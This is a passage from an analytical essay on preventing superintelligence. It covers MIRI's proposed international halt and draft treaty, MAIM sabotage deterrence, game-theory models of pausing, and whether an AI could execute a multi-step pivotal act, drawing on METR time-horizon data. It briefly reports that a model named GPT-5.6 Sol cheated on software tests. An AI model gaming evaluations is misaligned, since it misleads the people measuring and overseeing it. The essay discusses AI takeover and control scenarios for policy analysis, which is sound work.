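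However, a developer can't switch freely between the two kinds of plan. If it prepares for a treaty and fails to get one, it still has its technology. But if it spends years recruiting people for sabotage and rivals and governments find out, it will have a hard time persuading them to sign a treaty.

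## The case for letting no one gain a decisive advantage

Anyone who controlled an AI strong enough for a pivotal act could probably overrule every government. The rest of the world would have to hope that whoever controlled it had good judgment and that the AI was aligned. Some people conclude that nobody should have this power, whether a company, a country or a coalition of democracies. One way to prevent it is an international halt, in which states agree to stop work toward superintelligence and check that the others have stopped. Another is deterrence, in which states keep developing AI but expect their rivals to wreck any project that comes close to dominance.

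### Why MIRI turned to a halt

MIRI had reversed itself before. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017, the year of its post on minimal aligned AGI, it began a new engineering-heavy research program. By the end of 2020, Soares wrote that this program had "largely failed".

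In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI explained why it would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Until recently, it had seen much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in getting governments to stop it. It had since lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. People outside the field were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday.

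MIRI thought its new plan, to pursue policy efforts, was very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to. Critch's commenters had suspected that the whole dispute depended on comparing two small probabilities like these, and MIRI had now changed its mind about which was larger.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research than at advocacy, and expected more from persuading scientific advisers and laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter questioned the pessimism about alignment, guessing that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it, and alignment researchers might similarly be stuck on a shared wrong idea. This is a good reason to fund unusual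 research, but it hardly counts against a halt, since nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from the book but argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for a halt. They add that a government with no fear of misaligned AI might still want a halt to prevent mass unemployment or a war over the balance of power.

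### How the agreement would work

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted the agreement article by article, borrowing heavily from arms control treaties. The United States and China lead it because they do most frontier AI development and have enough influence to bring in almost everyone else. They are the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council tracks chips and coordinates inspections.

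The central limit is on the computing power that goes into training an AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training it. Their proposed limits are:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
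- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much compute. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

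Such limits would achieve little if someone had a large number of hidden chips. Owners would therefore have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full capacity, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cheat with one small cluster could train a banned model only very slowly. Intelligence agencies would look for larger hidden clusters by examining sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders.

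Better algorithms could make all these measures ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on more efficient AI chips. To detect violations, the two governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work, place auditors in high-risk organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for a government to keep track of many of them. But they admit that a small team with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI would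 be hard to find.

The draft's formal inspections are also weakest against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence. A country has to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the executive council approves the inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's data and relying on their spies to find what inspections miss.

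If a state or group tries to build one anyway, the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions", which include hacking the project, seizing its chips and, as a last resort, bombing its data centers. Members normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. A state that acts must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it has to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains a possible target. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions didn't stop its weapons program. A threat to bomb data centers is much less believable against a country that already has nuclear weapons.

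The draft would also leave the chips intact, so a country that openly broke the agreement might reach superintelligence before others could react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the world perhaps a decade of warning. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because they thought governments were more likely to accept it and because it lets people keep using existing AI. They concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and that governments could abuse its surveillance powers, but they argue that without it, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built.

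### Would a halt be a pivotal act?

A halt does what a pivotal act in the narrow sense, such as "burn all GPUs", was supposed to do, since it stops every rival project. But no AI carries it out and no single actor imposes it, so it fits Critch's description of a pivotal process. The draft also meets much of Yudkowsky's demand for detail, since it specifies which computers inspectors would watch. The halt is not voluntary for countries that refuse to join, because they may lose their data centers to an airstrike if they then build a dangerous AI.

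Whether a halt is a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's broader sense depends on what people do with the time. In his card game analogy, a halt interrupts the deal, and the odds improve only if somebody replaces black aces with red ones before the deal resumes.

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path in six stages. The halt takes effect in the fourth. In the fifth, the world works on alignment and tries to address misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. In the sixth, it builds superintelligence. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed with caution. The path could therefore end much as a pivotal act would begin, with one project building an extremely powerful AI, except that governments would have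 agreed to the project and would be monitoring it.

The draft would make some of the fifth stage's work harder. It bans the training of more capable models, so alignment researchers would have decades to study systems like today's but could not test their ideas on anything stronger. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend pausing late for this reason. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains its successors.

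MIRI's update mentions a practical advantage of enhancing human minds first, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. A regulator would struggle to judge when AI research could safely resume, whereas enhancing human intelligence is far less risky and its success is easier to recognize. In this version, the halt allows time for a pivotal act that needs no AI. MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

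If governments aren't ready to stop, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technical controls that would let them stop quickly if they later decided to. Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt the danger should accept this. Their 2025 survey of strategies, which lists about 400 open research questions, rates the risks of a halt and three alternatives as follows:

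| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad political lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of Barnett and Scher, who favor the first row. The ratings also assume that the halt is in force. A treaty that China secretly broke, or that a new American president abandoned after three years, would deserve worse ratings. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

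### Deterrence by sabotage

The last row of the table comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid.

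Sabotage could begin with spies or hackers who quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm reportedly damaged Iran's centrifuges. It could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, to physical strikes on data centers and the power plants that supply them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because large AI projects are easy to damage. They don't expect a moratorium to hold, since armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities it would forbid. They also reject trying to win a monopoly, because rivals would act to stop it. Others would see a company or country preparing a pivotal act as a target for the same kind of sabotage.

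The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why that logic doesn't carry over directly to a race for AGI. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, costs *I* to prepare, and leads to damage *D* if it fails. It is worth attempting only if the prize is greater than

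[*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π.

If a failed strike would start a war that does 100 units of damage, a strike with a 90% chance of success breaks even when the prize is worth about 11 units, ignoring the cost of preparation. With a 10% chance of success, the prize has to be worth 900 units. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of success low, so both sides can wait.

If the leader in a race for AGI succeeds, it dominates its rivals so completely that they can't strike back. If it loses control of its AI, they share in the disaster. Rivals therefore can't safely wait and rely on a threat to retaliate afterward. MAIM relies instead on a threat to act earlier, while the project is still vulnerable.

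For deterrence to work, rivals must be able to tell how far a project has advanced and to damage it, and both sides must roughly agree on how far is too far. Barnett and Scher think the first two conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but could stop holding if that changes. A project also has to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, yet open enough for a foreign government to watch and sabotage it. The airtight security that Aschenbrenner recommends to protect a lead would hide the progress that rivals need to see.

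The third condition has drawn the most pointed criticism. Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence had a clear red line because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, and the last step before dominance may look like the one before it. A government that reacts to every large data center will end up attacking ordinary businesses, but one that waits for proof that an AI is automating its own development may have only weeks left to act.

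MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds a similar assumption behind Yudkowsky's TIME article, which said that countries in a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. The assumption is that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress, and that interrupting it would keep smarter-than-human AI from being built. MIRI's own draft agreement also depends on such a stage, but is meant to create one through declared facilities and a FLOP threshold. Under MAIM, rivals have no agreement and must infer each other's limits from threats and espionage.

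Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence a promising alternative to a race. They expect it to slow the most advanced projects for a while, but doubt that it could stop AI progress for good. They also worry about escalation. If companies learn to protect their systems from hackers and other saboteurs, missile strikes may be the only threat left, and a standoff that depends on them would be dangerously unstable.

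Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is how to make those threats more stable. This is a fair answer to people who compare MAIM with peace, since the realistic alternative may be sabotage with no rules. It doesn't help much with the missing red line, because a state can't obey a limit it doesn't know about, even if its rival means the threat.

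Deterrence also protects the balance of power better than it protects against misaligned AI. Suppose the United States and China advance at the same pace, and each can see the other's progress well. Neither is about to dominate, so a government that fears only domination has no reason to sabotage the other. Both could still build an AI they can't control. A government would sabotage a rival for being reckless only if it feared losing control of AI, and a government that afraid should also be willing to restrain its own companies.

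### When would a state choose to pause?

Critics of a moratorium often argue that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that this depends on how bad a state thinks losing control would be. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

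Their model has two states, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. A racing state gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
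- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. A value of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- The technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead matters. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly decides the race.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model, a disaster was no worse than total defeat. Here *C* can make a disaster much worse than defeat, which makes a moratorium possible.

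Four situations, or "worlds", can result. In Preemption, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so bad that both pause without needing to trust each other. In Trust, each state pauses or races, whichever it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it.

Consider two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the harshest case that Roussel and colleagues plot. If *s* is the probability that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85, a state will match its rival's pause when

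*C* ≥ (*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equals, *q* is 0.5, and the threshold comes to 1.59. A second formula gives the cost at which a state will pause even though its rival is racing, which is 8.86. Below 1.59, both states race. Between the two values, they are in the world of Trust, and a treaty with good inspections could settle the matter. Above 8.86, they would pause without one.

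A capability gap changes these results in an unexpected way. Suppose the front-runner is ahead by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The same equations then give these outcomes:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Equal states | Front-runner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other | Front-runner pauses, laggard races |
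| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The front-runner will probably win anyway, so it gains little from the added risk of cutting corners. The laggard gives up more by pausing, because it will probably lose unless it cuts corners. If the harm from a disaster is set at 2, the gap makes the rivals unable to keep an agreement that equals could have kept. If the harm is set at 5, the gap makes the agreement safer, because the laggard knows that the front-runner will pause in any case and is frightened enough to pause too. An American lead could therefore help or hurt diplomacy, depending on how afraid China is.

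Much of this depends on the 15%, which in the model sets both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by it. A government might believe that racing is just as fast but has only a 1% chance of disaster. Changing only the risk in the formula raises the threshold for matching a rival's pause from 1.59 to about 38. So two governments could agree about how terrible extinction would be and still make opposite choices, because one thinks it is unlikely.

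The model's pause is also less demanding than MIRI's halt. In the model, pausing slows both states down, but one of them still eventually wins the contest with a perfectly safe superintelligence. States would find it harder to accept a ban that lasted for decades with no guarantee that anyone would solve alignment. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications, including the single move, the limit of two states and the treatment of each country as one rational actor. They expect adding more states to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

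They argue that governments' estimate of *C* is rising, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November, and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that officials have heard the warnings, but not that any government is near the threshold, because signing a declaration and funding an institute require governments to give up very little. It would be better evidence if a government gave up some capability it wanted and let a rival verify that it had.

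## How many steps a plan needs and how likely it is to work

States that agreed to a halt would share the work of enforcing it. A developer that wanted to stop every rival by itself would have to do all of that work, against its rivals' wishes. The phrase "burn all GPUs" names only part of this multi-step plan, although it sounds like a single action. The plan's stages depend on one another, so a failure at one stage can make the whole plan fail.

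If only one laboratory in the world could ever build a catastrophic AI, a single step, closing that laboratory, would end the danger. But many actors could eventually build one, including some that haven't started, so a plan has to stop all of them and keep them stopped.

### What a lasting worldwide stop requires

A developer acting alone would have to meet at least five requirements:

1. Find every project that could go on to build a dangerous AI, including secret ones.
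2. Reach all of them, so that none can simply continue.
3. Keep the stop in force while people try to replace what they lost.
4. Survive the reaction of governments, which would treat the stop as an attack.
5. Hand over to a lasting arrangement, so that the world's safety no longer depends on the group that acted.

The first two get harder with every additional project. If there are ten projects and the plan has a 95% chance of finding and stopping each one, it has only about a 60% chance of stopping all ten. Any project it misses will probably be the best hidden, which may well be a secret government project.

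Participants in the LessWrong discussions of pivotal acts used the third requirement to challenge Yudkowsky's own example, melting the world's GPUs. One noted that this would not be pivotal by itself, because factories could make more. Another doubted that leaving machines behind to destroy new GPUs would solve the problem, since people would design chips that didn't fit the machines' definition of a GPU. As algorithms improved, projects would also need fewer chips each year, so a stop aimed at large data centers would have to extend to much smaller ones.

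On the fourth requirement, a questioner asked Yudkowsky whether the nearest authority would arrest the team and confiscate its AI. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he could more easily imagine the head of a laboratory making an emergency pact with Singapore than anyone safely aligning the AI. The questioner doubted that a small country could keep such an AI from the major powers, especially after it had helped destroy a lot of other people's property.

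Yudkowsky also pointed out that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things, or credibly threaten to. This ability might keep governments from interfering, or it might provoke them, since it is the kind of power Christiano expects states to resist.

Other pivotal acts have different requirements. Enhancing human intelligence, for example, wouldn't involve attacking anyone, but something else would have to hold rivals back in the meantime.

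### The arithmetic of a long plan

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, all of which must work. If each step works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the plan works with probability *pⁿ*. A plan with twenty steps at 95% each has a 36% chance of working. Raising each step to 99% raises the plan's chance to 82%.

Retries greatly improve these odds. A step that works 95% of the time fails twice in a row 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so with one retry it works 99.75% of the time. A plan with twenty such steps works about 95% of the time.

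| Chance that each step works | All 20 steps work, no retries | All 20 steps work, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

Nobody knows how many steps a real plan would have, and twenty is only an illustration. A plan with a hundred steps, each 99% likely to work, would have a 37% chance of success without retries.

Retries also take time. If each step takes a week, the plan lasts 20 weeks when nothing goes wrong and 40 weeks when every step needs a second attempt. If each step has a 95% chance of working the first time, most plans would finish much closer to 20 weeks, because on average only one of the twenty steps needs a retry. There is a 98% chance that no more than three steps fail the first time, so 23 weeks would nearly always be enough.

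A less reliable AI needs much more time. If each step works only half the time, but the AI can notice every failure and try again as often as it likes, the plan takes 40 weeks on average. A developer can therefore make up for poor reliability with time, as long as the AI's failures are harmless and it can detect them. The developer's rivals keep working during those weeks, so someone who expects a complex plan will also want a large lead.

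### Where the arithmetic misleads

The steps of a real plan aren't independent. If one hidden flaw, such as a wrong belief about where the rival projects are, caused all the failures and existed 5% of the time, the whole plan would work 95% of the time without any retries, instead of 36%. But retries wouldn't help, because the AI would repeat the same mistake. A failure in one step can also make the next step harder, and then the plan's chance of success could be lower than 36%.

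Good plans also include alternatives in case one approach fails. A different method is usually a better backup than a second attempt at the first, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason. Critics who estimate a plan's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of many steps often leave out these alternatives, so they may treat some steps as essential when the plan could succeed without them.

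A retry also helps only if the AI notices that the step failed. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of working and a retry if it fails. If the AI notices only half of its failures, the chance that all twenty steps work drops from 95% to 59%. A failure to find a secret project is especially hard to notice, because the developer would see the same thing if no such project existed.

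Yudkowsky's objection to retries is that other people would notice the first visible failure. Rivals would then protect themselves and governments would intervene. If this ruled out retries at every step, the plan's chance of success would fall back to 36%. But the objection is more plausible for some steps than for others, since rivals can't see a failed calculation inside the developer's own computers. If 15 of the 20 steps allow a retry and five don't, the plan works about 75% of the time, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from those five.

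If Yudkowsky is right that alignment has to work on the first critical try, then alignment is one of the steps that can't be retried. A developer with a 50% chance of having aligned its AI has at most a 50% chance of carrying out the plan safely, however well it has planned the other steps.

The model also treats every outcome short of complete success as the same. A plan that stopped nine of ten projects might give the world more time, or it might let the tenth win the race. A plan that failed at the fourth requirement could start a war. So two plans with a 36% chance of success could differ greatly in how bad failure would be.

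### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Most of the evidence on how reliably AI systems complete long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, the length of the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A 50% horizon of two hours means that METR expects the system to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the system may finish them much faster. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

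The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of surviving to the end then declines like a radioactive sample, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. If *T*₅₀ is that horizon, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability

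0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5),

which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can sink the whole, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. This is the same chain of steps as in the arithmetic above, without the retries.

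Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Ord's formula would give it an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a report from the news aggregator Blockchain.News, puts the 80% horizon at just over three hours. If that is right, the model was less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate predicts.

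Earlier models show the same discrepancy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's formula predicts they would be about three times shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, while the formula predicts 93 minutes.

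The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network is closer to a multi-step plan. It has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can complete it, and judges the model about as capable at such attacks as Mythos, or slightly worse. Without retries, an agent needs an average success rate of 93% per step to complete 32 independent steps in one attempt out of ten, and 98% to complete them in half its attempts. Ord's formula gives an agent with a 16-hour half-life a 42% chance of completing a 20-hour task.

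These systems can already carry out plans of a few dozen steps in a simulation, but a worldwide stop would involve many networks, much that isn't on any network, and people who change their behavior once they notice what is happening.

### Do agents fail less as they go on?

Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*. The risk of failure stays constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI systems, compared with about 0.37 for people.

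This makes success more likely on very long tasks and less likely on short ones. With *k* = 0.6, a system with a 16-hour half-life has an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours, fairly close to the figure reported for Mythos. Its 99% horizon is about 50 seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as this type of curve does. Ord therefore called the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

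The falling risk may also reflect a changing mix of tasks rather than a more reliable agent. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in each hour of an easy task and 50% of the time in each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy. In the first hour, 30% of the attempts fail. Most of those are on hard tasks, so easy tasks make up more of what is left. The failure rate drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third, although the agent's hourly risk on each task stays the same.

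Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that no horizon curve of the usual kinds can rule out a risk that *rises* during a task, and proposes using repeated runs to tell the possibilities apart. If *S*(*t*) is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length *t*, then in Zhao's model two separate runs both succeed with probability

*S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*).

When the risk is constant (*k* = 1), the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the first chance is higher, *k* is above 1 and the risk is rising.

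For all five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's estimates from runs in separate batches pointed to rising risk, as one would expect if errors compound. In newer data, they did so for three of the five models Zhao could test this way. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, the evidence of rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models. The method also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that long tasks aren't harder than short ones for some reason other than their length. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that an agent becomes more trustworthy the further it gets into a plan.

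Retries help less when an agent keeps failing at the same tasks. METR reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. One retry would raise that to 58%, compared with 75% if failures were pure chance, and no number of retries would raise it above 67%.

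Other models showed the same pattern. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time at a given task. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. The calculation in which one retry raises the chance of success from 36% to 95% is therefore too optimistic for an AI that simply tries the same thing again. The AI needs another method, help from a different system, or time for people to find out what went wrong.

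Dividing the plan into smaller steps may also help less than hoped. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Splitting a half-hour step into ten short ones could therefore leave the AI with ten steps, each about as hard as the original.

### How far current systems are from a week-long step

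Each step in the twenty-step example took a week, which we can assume means 40 hours of expert work. Under Ord's original model, an AI that completed such a step 95% of the time would need a 50% horizon of about 540 hours, or 34 times the 16 hours measured for Mythos. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the increase would take about three years. Progress has sped up since then, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the increase would take about 20 months, until around the end of 2027, and reaching 99% reliability would take about 30 months.

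That projection is uncertain because it starts from a figure METR can't measure well. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the evaluators counted the cheating. Measurements at shorter task lengths are more stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

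METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the title of its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that require judgment. They designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A plan to stop every AI project would depend on judgment throughout, for instance in deciding what counts as a dangerous project and predicting how a government would react.

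Success rates on real work are also lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite this fast improvement, the October estimates put the 50% horizon for this work at under four hours.

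The OpenAI figures also allow a rough check on Ord's first model. Tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, so a constant failure rate would cut the success rate from 46% to 21%. The actual figure was 35%. The slower decline could mean that agents recover from mistakes, or only that the tasks vary a lot in difficulty, which they clearly do. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users. If a job needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, an agent would complete all three about 7% of the time.

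Ramez Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. By his analysis, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He is right that real work is the better guide to a real plan. But an AI company's everyday research is only one kind of real work, and the agents were less capable than the AI that Yudkowsky has in mind. The figures are evidence against a pivotal act by today's systems, which hardly anyone proposes, but they are weaker evidence about what a much stronger system could do.

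### What happened with Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is an example of a long plan carried out by capable people. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had one kind of target, knew exactly what equipment it used, and could draw on their intelligence services. Even so, the worm destroyed only about a tenth of Iran's centrifuges. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the operation set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Skeptics thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the machines and its enrichment soon recovered.

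An engineer in the LessWrong discussion used Stuxnet to argue against pivotal acts. Stuxnet had to work against only one country's program, while a worldwide stop would have to work against every project, each with different equipment and some with spare machines in storage. Disabling a tenth of the world's AI chips would be a serious crime but would barely slow the race.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Stuxnet's makers were human and may have wanted to stay hidden more than they wanted to destroy everything at once. They could also try again for a while, and they released more than one version before security researchers identified the worm in 2010. Once Iran knew what to look for, repeating the operation became much harder. That fits Yudkowsky's view that retries disappear when the other side notices, though it took longer than you would expect from a strict reading of his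 argument.

### Can a superintelligence skip the factory?

The same engineer objected more broadly that intelligence isn't the main thing holding such plans back. In his experience, thinking of a solution took less than 1% of the effort of building a working system. The rest went into building it, finding out why it failed and rebuilding it. A superintelligence might design a revolutionary machine in an afternoon, but people would still have to build it with today's tools, or build the tools first.

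Before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, standard electronic components typically took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. During the shortage, some took a year or more. Even with a working factory, new chips took roughly 14 to 24 weeks to get from raw material to finished product. A project that invented its own components would need a chain of new production lines, each of which could fail. Even with a perfect design, a contractor could wire something incorrectly. And if physicists don't know enough to simulate the machine exactly, the AI has to run experiments.

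The project would be hard to hide because it would need billions of dollars, a large factory and many contractors, some of whom would talk. Rivals would try to hire the contractors, and governments would ask questions. The engineer accepted that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world. But he thought a hostile AI would face the same delay as an obedient one, because neither could use machines that nobody had built yet.

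Suppose that five of the twenty steps require new hardware, that each attempt takes 15 weeks, and that half of the attempts fail. Those five steps would take 150 weeks on average, or nearly three years. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would shorten the other fifteen steps, but most of the 150 weeks would remain. A developer with a one-year lead would have time for only three attempts in total across the five steps, and one with a two-year lead would have time for only six.

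Defenders of the idea can reply in several ways. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to use biology, in which cells already make complicated machinery at molecular scale, so it wouldn't need to build a new industry first. The AI could also learn more from each experiment than people do, or prepare several designs at once so that one failure wouldn't add another 15 weeks. Some candidate acts, such as persuading governments, require no new hardware. A developer with a government's support could also use existing factories openly.

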